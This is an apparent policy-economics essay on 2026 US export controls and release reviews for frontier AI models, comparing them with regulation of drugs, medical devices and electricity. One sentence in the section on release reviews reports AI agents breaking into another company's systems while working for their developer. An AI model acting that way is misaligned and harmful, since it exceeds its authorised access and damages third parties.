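The government backed the suspension of Anthropic's models with a legal order, though its legal basis may not have been sound. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software was not one.

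The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer sees only the model's answers, not its files. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities by training on enough of those answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the rules exempt a program's machine-readable code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer it. A customer sued on 23 June, but Anthropic got its models back through negotiation.

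For GPT-5.6, the government made only a request. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026).

That is right as an account of formal authority. The June order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, and Just Security, an online law and policy forum, argues that a compulsory scheme would need a statute that the order doesn't invoke. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, which *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) treats as an implicit threat to every developer.

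| Measure | Legal basis | What the developer could lawfully do | Why it might comply anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | Instructions to federal agencies; no duty on developers | Decline to take part | Fear of harsher treatment later |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law, on a disputed reading | Seek a licence or sue, but obey meanwhile | Criminal penalties |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | None | Launch to everyone | The recent suspension of Anthropic's models |

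How much this pressure mattered is uncertain. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's suspension, and OpenAI gave its own safety reasons for releasing in phases. Still, the government seems to have had some real authority over a decision that formally belonged to OpenAI. Unlike in Aghion and Tirole's model, that authority probably came at least partly from the government's power to harm OpenAI in other ways.

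### How a release decision affects training

A developer decides how much to spend on a training run partly by estimating what the model will earn. A delay lowers that estimate if it uses up time when the model would have been ahead of its rivals. That time may be short. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says the 90 days in the earlier draft would have been longer than a product cycle.

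Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model adds $20 million a day to a developer's income after the cost of serving customers. (Anthropic's total revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026.) The extra income stops when a rival launches a better model, 120 days after the planned release, so each day of delay costs $20 million. A 30-day delay costs $600 million of the $2.4 billion the model would have earned, and a 19-day delay costs $380 million. Either loss is of the same order of magnitude as the computing cost of a final training run of 10²⁶ operations.

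The delay also changes how large a model is worth training. Suppose the developer could spend another $500 million on the run and earn another $5 million a day. The larger model would bring in an extra $600 million over 120 days, for a profit of $100 million, but only $450 million over 90 days. With only 90 days, the developer would choose the smaller run.

| Delay | Income lost on the original model | Share of its income at the frontier | Profit from enlarging the run |
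|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $100m |
| 14 days (sought by some in the industry) | $280m | 12% | $30m |
| 19 days (roughly Fable's time offline) | $380m | 16% | $5m |
| 30 days (the June order's maximum) | $600m | 25% | −$50m |
| 90 days (the earlier draft's maximum) | $1,800m | 75% | −$350m |

These losses are based on the rival launching on schedule. If a review delayed the rival by 30 days too, the developer would still have 120 days at the frontier, but they would start a month later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay would cost the developer about $20 million instead of $600 million. A review that applies to every competitor should therefore discourage investment much less than an order against one company, although foreign rivals may not wait.

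A developer can also run its own safety tests during the government's review, so the review might add no delay if the developer had already planned a month of testing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

A review threshold has a stronger effect on size. If only the larger model in the example counted as a covered frontier model, it would earn 90 × 25 = $2,250 million, or $1,750 million after the extra training cost. The smaller model would earn $2,400 million with no review. The developer would lose $650 million by enlarging the run, so it would keep the model small or train it on fewer cyber skills. That could be good if those skills are the danger. But the real threshold is classified, so a developer planning a run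 may not know whether the model will cross it, although the order lets developers ask about models still under development.

A suspension matters less if it is unlikely and short. A 10% chance of losing 19 days would cost the developer an expected $38 million, while a 10% chance of losing the model for good at launch would cost $240 million. The terms for restoring a suspended model therefore matter a good deal to investment, but Commerce's letter of 30 June gave none for a future suspension, which leaves developers exposed to a form of hold-up.

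The June suspension may also have affected research directly. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't use the company's most capable released models, even inside its offices. Anthropic hasn't said how much work it lost as a result. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, a similar order could slow the next training run even if it didn't cover training.

### Looking for an effect on investment

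Investment in frontier AI didn't visibly fall after June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May funding round. The threat of another shutdown then made the company's plans to sell shares less certain, but it still issued a prospectus, and its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by November.

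The controls on releases also did not stop developers' training plans. According to Poleg's figures, the record amount of computation used for training was still rising in August. OpenAI did pause training that summer, but for its own safety reasons.

None of this shows that the controls were harmless. Suppose a developer's spending grew from $100 billion to $150 billion under the controls but would have reached $160 billion without them. An observer would see 50% growth and miss the $10 billion loss. To measure that loss, researchers would need to compare the developer with similar ones that didn't face the controls. But the leading American developers all faced the same administration at the same time, and Chinese developers differ in too many other ways, including access to chips. Comparing American developers just above and just below the review threshold would be better, but outsiders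 don't know where the threshold is.

Demand was also rising, which would have encouraged spending whatever the government did. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so they had made many of the commitments before the June order. Capital spending by the big technology companies is a poor test for the same reason, since much of their spending in late 2026 probably followed earlier decisions. New contracts for computing in late 2027 and 2028 would be a better test.

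Predictions of serious harm are no better supported. On 30 June, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic that day, and GPT-5.6 was on general sale nine days later. Controls that brief might affect investment too little for anyone to detect.

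### What the critics object to

Much of the criticism is about secrecy, which keeps developers from planning to meet the government's standard. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI. She also cites reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

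Officials also have wide discretion. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) argues from a libertarian position that an "FDA for AI" would be a mistake, but that the informal system lacks even the FDA's technical grounds, predictability and congressional oversight. He is probably right about predictability. But the informal system was faster for GPT-5.6, which waited 13 days, while the FDA's median review of a new drug takes about 9.9 months.

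The system may favour large companies and political allies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the framework, while the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have early access to new models and that nobody has published how the government chooses them. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a friendlier competitor release its own.

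The evidence that the June suspension was political retaliation is circumstantial. The administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February. The order covered only Fable and Mythos, although Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. But the Amazon report gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to the dispute, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

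### The case for reviewing releases

Some critics support reviews in principle. De Mooy notes that governments have reviewed technologies with civilian and military uses for decades. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that early access may help officials find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse before a model's public release. It also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to reveal the risks.

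A review can be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduces the chance of a very costly disaster. Suppose a 30-day delay cost society $600 million, the same amount it cost the developer in the example. The review would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.03 percentage points, or the chance of a cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage by 3 percentage points. The true cost to society is probably lower, because some customers would spend the money on other models instead.

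It is unclear whether the 2026 reviews achieved reductions of that size. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the gain in safety was small. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but others could check it by repeating the test on the older models. Axios reports extra tests and meetings for GPT-5.6 but no specific danger that they uncovered.

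Release reviews also don't cover harm caused by AI that a developer uses internally. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems while working for OpenAI, not for a customer, so a stricter release review would not have prevented the break-in.

De Mooy proposes a time limit for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Developers would also get written reasons and could appeal. This would replace what is in practice an open-ended right of approval with a veto that has a deadline. According to Axios' *Scoop* of 27 June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also want a codified process. In the example, the larger training run would still be worthwhile for a developer that knew the review would take 14 days, but not for one that had to plan for 30.

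## What happened to investment under outside control in medicine and electricity

The release controls of 2026 were too brief and too recent for anyone to measure their effect on investment. Medicines, medical devices and electricity offer better evidence because regulators have controlled them for decades, and economists have compared what companies did under stricter and looser rules. Outside control could change investment in these industries by delaying a company's income, putting money it had already spent at risk, guaranteeing it a return, or reassuring its customers. None of the studies below is about AI, so any conclusion drawn from them about training runs is an inference.

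### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962 the FDA, the US drug regulator, had something close to a veto over new drugs. A company submitted evidence that its drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse it. After reports that the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked as well, and let the FDA change or halt clinical trials. It also replaced the veto with an approval right that had no deadline, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

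Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the new chemical entities that reached the US market, meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, he fitted a model to the years 1948–62 that predicts the number of new drugs from prescriptions filled, spending on doctors and the number of new drugs already introduced. The model predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributes the whole fall to the law.

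The United States also fell behind Britain in introducing new drugs. It introduced 1.13 times as many as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The fall in the number of new drugs overstates the fall in investment, because each drug cost more to develop. Peltzman estimates that the average cost in 1963–69 was $13.4 million in 1970 dollars, about twice the $6.9 million it would have been had the law not changed.

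To test whether the drugs kept off the market were ineffective, Peltzman tracked the market share of drugs introduced just before the law, reasoning that doctors would gradually abandon any that didn't work. These drugs held 8.3% of their markets after one year and still held 8.3% after four. He concluded that the law saved patients very little money on useless drugs while depriving them of many good ones. He estimated the net loss at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

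The paper started a long argument. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the same journal. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to studies of over-strict approval.

The evidence that the flow of new drugs fell is fairly strong, but it is less certain how much of the fall the law caused. Peltzman had only 15 yearly observations from before the law. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted, which his model explains by changes in demand. Thalidomide itself may have made companies and doctors more cautious.

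His estimate of the waste is weaker. Many patients recover without treatment, so doctors may keep prescribing a drug that does nothing, and a steady market share is poor evidence that the drug works. The FDA later reviewed drugs it had approved before 1962 and found many ineffective for their claimed uses. The paper also leaves out any effect on safety, which was the reason Congress acted when it did.

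### What delay does to the choice of projects

A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and companies tend to file long before they can sell the drug. A drug that reaches the market six years after filing has 14 years of protection left, while one that takes 16 years has only four. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid drugs that take a long time to test, even valuable ones.

Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015), looked for this effect in cancer research. Trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are short because researchers soon learn whether patients live longer. Trials of prevention or early-stage treatment take much longer. Budish and colleagues found that private companies invested less in projects that needed long trials, and patients appear to have lost many years of life as a result. They give the fixed patent term and companies'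 excessive preference for quick returns as possible reasons.

The main problem with this comparison is that early-stage and late-stage cancers differ in other ways, and researchers may have had better ideas for treating one than the other. But the bias against long projects was weaker in blood cancers, where researchers have long been able to judge a treatment by blood counts and similar measures without waiting to see how long patients live. That suggests the length of trials itself affects investment. Most of the delay comes from observing patients, so a faster regulator would remove only part of it. Accepting an earlier measure of success would remove more, provided the measure predicts survival.

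Evidence on medical devices in Europe is thinner. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that delays under the EU's newer device rules reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports until 2026. In a model published that year, adding three years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%, though the size of the increase depends on how the model is calibrated.

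### Why the first device of its kind waits longer

In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of each kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the FDA approval process than the ones that followed it. The data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007.

Stern estimates that the delay costs more than 7% of the cost of bringing a device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports $6.7 million on top of an average $94 million. In an earlier version in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), Stern estimates that the delay takes up 16–21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself.

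Stern finds little support for the idea that the first device in a category faces a longer review because regulators need time to understand a new technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned versions into new product categories, and the first device in each category still faced a longer review, although the FDA had understood the technology for years. The FDA did shorten reviews by publishing objective guidelines on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it.

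Pioneers therefore bear part of the cost of working out a procedure that their competitors then use for free. Stern also finds that smaller companies, which can least afford a delay, are less likely to be pioneers. These findings are associations, and the sample includes only approved devices, not those that companies abandoned or never developed. Pioneers might also write worse applications, but the effect of the guidelines is hard to explain unless unclear requirements were part of the problem.

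In a related finding from Stern's thesis, FDA expert advisers with financial ties to the industry were 18% more likely to vote for a new device at 110 meetings on new products. The pattern came from votes for competitors' products. Stern suggests that the advisers may have been clearing the way for later products from the companies they had ties to.

Approval requirements can also protect the first company to develop a product by making it harder for others to follow. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that after the United States lowered the barriers to generic drugs (cheaper copies of existing drugs) in 2017, more companies entered and prices fell. In the study's model, easier entry for generics discourages the invention of new drugs, but the benefit to consumers outweighs this loss. Removing an approval requirement can therefore reduce some kinds of investment while raising others.

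### What approval tells buyers

A buyer who doubts that a new product works may wait or choose an older one. If approval gives buyers reliable information, it can raise demand and make investment more attractive. Peltzman acknowledged this possibility but found no sign of it. One year after introduction, new drugs held 8.3% of their markets before the law and 3.9% after it.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015; final version 2020) makes a better comparison, between the US and EU markets for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart. The FDA requires evidence that a stent is safe and effective, which often means a large randomised trial. In the EU at the time, private certifiers checked only safety. Many stents were therefore on sale in Europe while their makers were still testing them for the US market. Grennan and Town collected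 monthly prices and quantities from hospitals in both places from 2004 to 2013.

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of a stent sold in both places | 10 months earlier | Later |
| Stents with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in the EU | 85% of approved stents |

European doctors had much more choice but knew less about what they were choosing. When a stent was in a US trial, European hospitals' use of it became steadier and rose on average. Neither happened for other stents. One would expect this pattern if doctors learned from the trials and preferred products they knew more about. Grennan and Town found almost no sign that doctors learned from using the stents, since nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome.

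They then built a model to weigh the value of this information against the loss from waiting for it. In the model, the EU could raise the total gain to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5–8% by requiring more testing, and the best policy has trials at least six months longer than the EU's. They couldn't statistically distinguish US policy from the best one. If doctors could learn as much from monitoring after launch as from trials, at no extra cost, the total gain would rise by up to 19%.

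The estimates cover only stents, which doctors choose with care and researchers can test well. They also take each stent's invention as given, so they don't count stents that nobody developed because US approval was too expensive. Both studies could be right, because Peltzman mostly measured the products that never reached the market, while Grennan and Town measured what people learned about those that did.

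### When the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA loosened its requirements for medical devices. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices need premarket approval backed by clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices usually only have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories. The FDA has moved some established kinds of device into a lower class, and Rogers compared them with similar devices that stayed in the same class. The table shows changes relative to those similar devices.

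| Outcome | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 140% to 337% more patents and applications for new devices | 62% more, but not clearly in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | 600% more, from a base of 0.1 a year | 72% more, judging by patents |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm | No clear change overall, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | 61–71% fewer hospitalisations, and probably fewer deaths |

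After devices moved out of Class III, new applications rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA approval and about 50% among those with the most. Patents don't measure spending, but they rose gradually over several years, as one would expect if companies had started new research. An immediate jump would have suggested that they were only filing for inventions they already had.

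Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries after devices moved to Class I largely to liability. Makers of devices that met the FDA's requirements for Class II had some protection against lawsuits. They lost it when a device moved to Class I, so careless design became more expensive. Large companies, which had the assets to pay damages, then filed many more patents that mentioned safety. Small companies responded less, and injuries from their devices also fell less. In 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for some devices that had already lost their protection from lawsuits, and Rogers found no change in safety. That makes lawsuits a more likely cause of the earlier improvement than competition or new technology.

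A device's age mattered too. Rogers estimates that moving a device out of Class III tends to raise the share of reported problems that involve serious harm if the device has been around for less than about 30 years, and to lower it if the device is older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the cutoff is about 63 years. These ages are imprecise, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that engineers have learned how older devices fail and can design against those failures.

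The main weakness is that the FDA chose to move devices whose risks it considered manageable, so the results don't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a random device, let alone a new and dangerous one. The estimates for moves out of Class III also rest on only 12 decisions.

### A guaranteed return and too much capital

Electricity regulators instead control investment through prices, which they set because power companies often have local monopolies. They usually let a company recover its operating costs and earn a fixed percentage on the capital it has invested. The company mostly decides what to build, and the regulator decides which costs customers must pay.

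Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, showed that this gives the company a reason to invest too much. They were writing about telephone and telegraph companies, but economists later tested the idea mainly on electricity. Let R be the company's revenue, L its labour and other running inputs, w their price, K its capital and r the yearly cost of capital. The regulator limits what is left after running costs to a return s on capital:

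R − wL ≤ sK

If the company earns as much as the limit allows, its profit is

R − wL − rK = (s − r)K

When the allowed return s is higher than the cost of capital r, profit rises with the amount of capital. The company can't build without end, because customers will pay only so much, but it will use more capital than it needs for the electricity it sells. An unregulated company would add capital until the last unit brought in extra revenue of r. The regulated company continues until that extra revenue falls to

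r − (s − r) × λ/(1 − λ)

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the company would gain from a slightly looser limit. If r is 8%, s is 10% and λ is 0.5, the company behaves as though capital cost only 6%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company can choose between two power plants with the same output. Capital costs 8% a year.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $1bn | $2bn |
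| Fuel and staff per year | $100m | $50m |
| Full cost per year | $180m | $210m |
| Company's profit if the allowed return is 10% | $20m | $40m |
| Company's profit if the allowed return is 6% | −$20m | −$40m |

At an allowed return of 10%, the company prefers Plant B. Customers pay $50 million a year more than they would for Plant A, of which $20 million is extra profit and $30 million is waste. At 6%, the company would rather build as little as possible.

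In early tests, Courville (1974), Spann (1974) and Petersen (1975) found signs of excess capital in American power companies, while Boyes (1976) found none. One reason for the different results may be that regulators don't hold a company to a fixed return every day. As Joskow (1974) pointed out, they set prices and may leave them unchanged for years, so a company that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings.

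More recent work has better comparisons. Cicala (2015), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared American power plants that left this kind of regulation with matched plants that remained under it. The deregulated plants tended to cut their sulphur emissions in less capital-intensive ways. They also paid substantially less for coal, so guaranteed cost recovery seems to have weakened the incentive to bargain as well. The evidence on capital covers equipment choices at existing plants and doesn't show whether regulated companies built too many plants.

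### Refusing to pay for a finished plant

During the 1980s, several US state regulators refused to let power companies charge customers for part of the cost of finished plants, many of them nuclear plants that had gone far over budget. These decisions, known as disallowances, came after the companies had spent the money, so they are an example of the danger that hold-up theory describes.

In *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, Lyon and Mayo (2005) studied how power companies interpreted regulators' decisions to disallow costs. If regulators were taking advantage of money already sunk, every power company in the state had reason to invest less, but if regulators were punishing bad management, a well-run company had little to fear. Lyon and Mayo found that a disallowance against one company generally didn't reduce investment by others in the state, except those that owned nuclear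 plants. This fits punishment better than opportunism, though nuclear owners may also have been learning that their own projects were in trouble.

The result may understate the deterrent effect in other industries, because a power company usually has a legal duty to serve its customers and can't refuse to build just because it distrusts the regulator.

Lim and Yurukoglu (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, studied investment in local electricity networks. Once a company has installed its equipment, the regulator is tempted to set a low return, because the equipment will stay in place anyway. Using data on American companies, they estimated a model in which companies foresee this and invest too little in preventing power cuts.

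They also found that regulators in more conservative states allow higher returns, but companies there lose more electricity on the way to customers. Higher returns reduce the underinvestment, but regulators who allow them also seem to tolerate more waste. No state has a regulator that can bind itself completely, so the estimated benefit of a fully binding promise comes from the model, not from direct observation.

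The same kind of regulation can lead a company to invest too much or too little, depending on the return it expects. In the example above, the regulator allows a 10% return and capital costs 8%. If the company has a 20% chance of earning nothing on a plant because the regulator disallows it, the expected return falls to 8% and the company no longer has a reason to overbuild. If the chance is higher, it has a reason to build too little. If the company would also lose the capital itself, a much smaller chance of disallowance would have the same effects.

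### What made nuclear plants expensive

People who oppose strict control of AI often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulation ruined. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the rise in costs using five decades of American data. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs, which are costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design also cost more than the first, although experience should have made them cheaper.

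Regulation may still have mattered, because its costs can appear as low productivity or extra supervision, as when a new rule makes workers redo a finished wall. A breakdown by type of cost can't fully separate these costs from those with other causes. But it does show that counting safety rules alongside a rising price isn't enough to prove the rules caused the rise, and that poor management and difficult sites could have raised costs a good deal under looser regulation too.

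### How much applies to training runs

The table sorts the findings by mechanism and lists what would have to be true of AI for each to apply. Peltzman's and Rogers's results don't fit in a single row because they combine the effects of delay, testing costs and the risk of refusal.

| Mechanism | Evidence | What must be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Cancer research leans away from long projects; the first device of a kind waits longer | Months of delay must cost the developer a lot |
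| Refusal after spending | Companies underinvest in power networks; disallowances deterred mainly nuclear owners | The developer must be unable to use the investment for something else |
| Guaranteed return | Regulated power plants chose more capital-intensive equipment | Someone must promise to repay the developer's capital with a profit |
| Reassurance | European hospitals used stents more while US trials were under way | Tests must be informative, and buyers must care about the results |

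The findings on delay matter more for AI because it changes faster than medicine. In Stern's data, delay took up 16–21% of the pioneer's time alone on the market. An AI model that leads its rivals for 120 days, as in the earlier release example, would lose the same share in 19 to 25 days. At the earlier invented cost of $0.5 billion a month, a 7.2-month delay would cost a developer $3.6 billion, or 36% of the cost of a $10 billion run. Stern's estimate for a device was about 7%.

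Budish and colleagues' finding about project choice could apply too, although AI developers rely less on patents. If approval took longer for unfamiliar designs, developers would have a reason to keep enlarging familiar ones, even when an unfamiliar design might be safer. Stern's result on guidelines suggests that a regulator could reduce this incentive by publishing what an application must contain. But the guidelines would need frequent revision, and a revision during a run would again leave the developer unsure of the requirements.

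There are also very few frontier developers. Stern could compare three decades of approvals, and Rogers could compare a device the FDA moved with others it didn't. A regulator overseeing five to ten developers would have trouble learning from experience whether its rules discouraged investment. It would also deal with pioneers more often, since almost every frontier run is the first of its size.

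Rogers's finding that lighter rules attract many small companies probably doesn't carry over to large AI training runs. In an industry survey that Rogers cites, approval-related work for a Class III device costs an average of $75 million. That is most of the $94 million total that Fierce Biotech reports, if the two figures are comparable. In the AI example, an application costs $0.2 billion and the run costs $10 billion, so a cheaper application would help little if a small company can't afford the run. Rules that required permission for much smaller runs could still keep such companies out.

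Several of the medical results apply less well to AI training runs, because the harm can fall on third parties. A hospital wants to know whether a stent works because its own patients will suffer if it doesn't. A company that buys an AI system has a similar interest in ordinary reliability, so approval might raise demand for a system that gives legal or medical advice. But the company has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that the developer's next training run harms strangers. The reassurance effect is therefore unlikely to make developers welcome outside control of catastrophic risk.

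Peltzman's method of judging a law by what buyers were willing to pay would also leave out most of the reason for regulating training. His evidence that requiring approval can greatly reduce the number of new products still holds, but we can't use it to judge whether having fewer training runs would be bad. Patients bear the loss when a drug never reaches the market, whereas a training run that never happens might have harmed far more people than it helped.

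Rogers's result on liability applies only to harm that a developer can pay for. In a $2 trillion disaster, even the largest developer would be like Rogers's small companies, unable to pay for all the harm it caused. The improvement in Class I devices therefore does not justify replacing approval of frontier runs with liability alone.

Tests of AI are also less certain than clinical trials. Grennan and Town's case for longer testing depends on trials that showed doctors how well a stent worked. If a test can't distinguish a safe run from a dangerous one, extending it by six months causes as much delay as extending a good test, but brings little benefit. They also found that doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, which suggests that a regulator relying on experience after release must arrange for someone to record what happens. Rogers's age limits also suggest caution, because no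 frontier model has anything like a 30-year record and a new model may fail in ways that its predecessors didn't. A regulator might relax its rules for runs that closely repeat an old design, but not merely because the developer has trained many models.

Reusable hardware mainly affects how the evidence on late refusal applies to AI. A developer can usually put its chips to other work, whereas a half-built nuclear plant or a cable buried under a street has almost no other use. The underinvestment that Lim and Yurukoglu found should therefore be milder for chips than for power networks. Their argument for binding promises still holds, because the regulator's temptation to change the terms after the developer has spent the money doesn't depend on the technology.

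The Averch–Johnson effect doesn't apply to developers today, because no regulator guarantees them a return. It could apply if a government paid for a national AI project at cost plus a percentage, or compensated developers for refused runs at more than they had spent. Either arrangement would reward a developer for making runs larger and more expensive. The effect may already matter for the power companies that build plants and lines for data centres, since many of them earn a regulated return. If a planned training run never happened, the power companies' other customers might have to pay for unneeded equipment.
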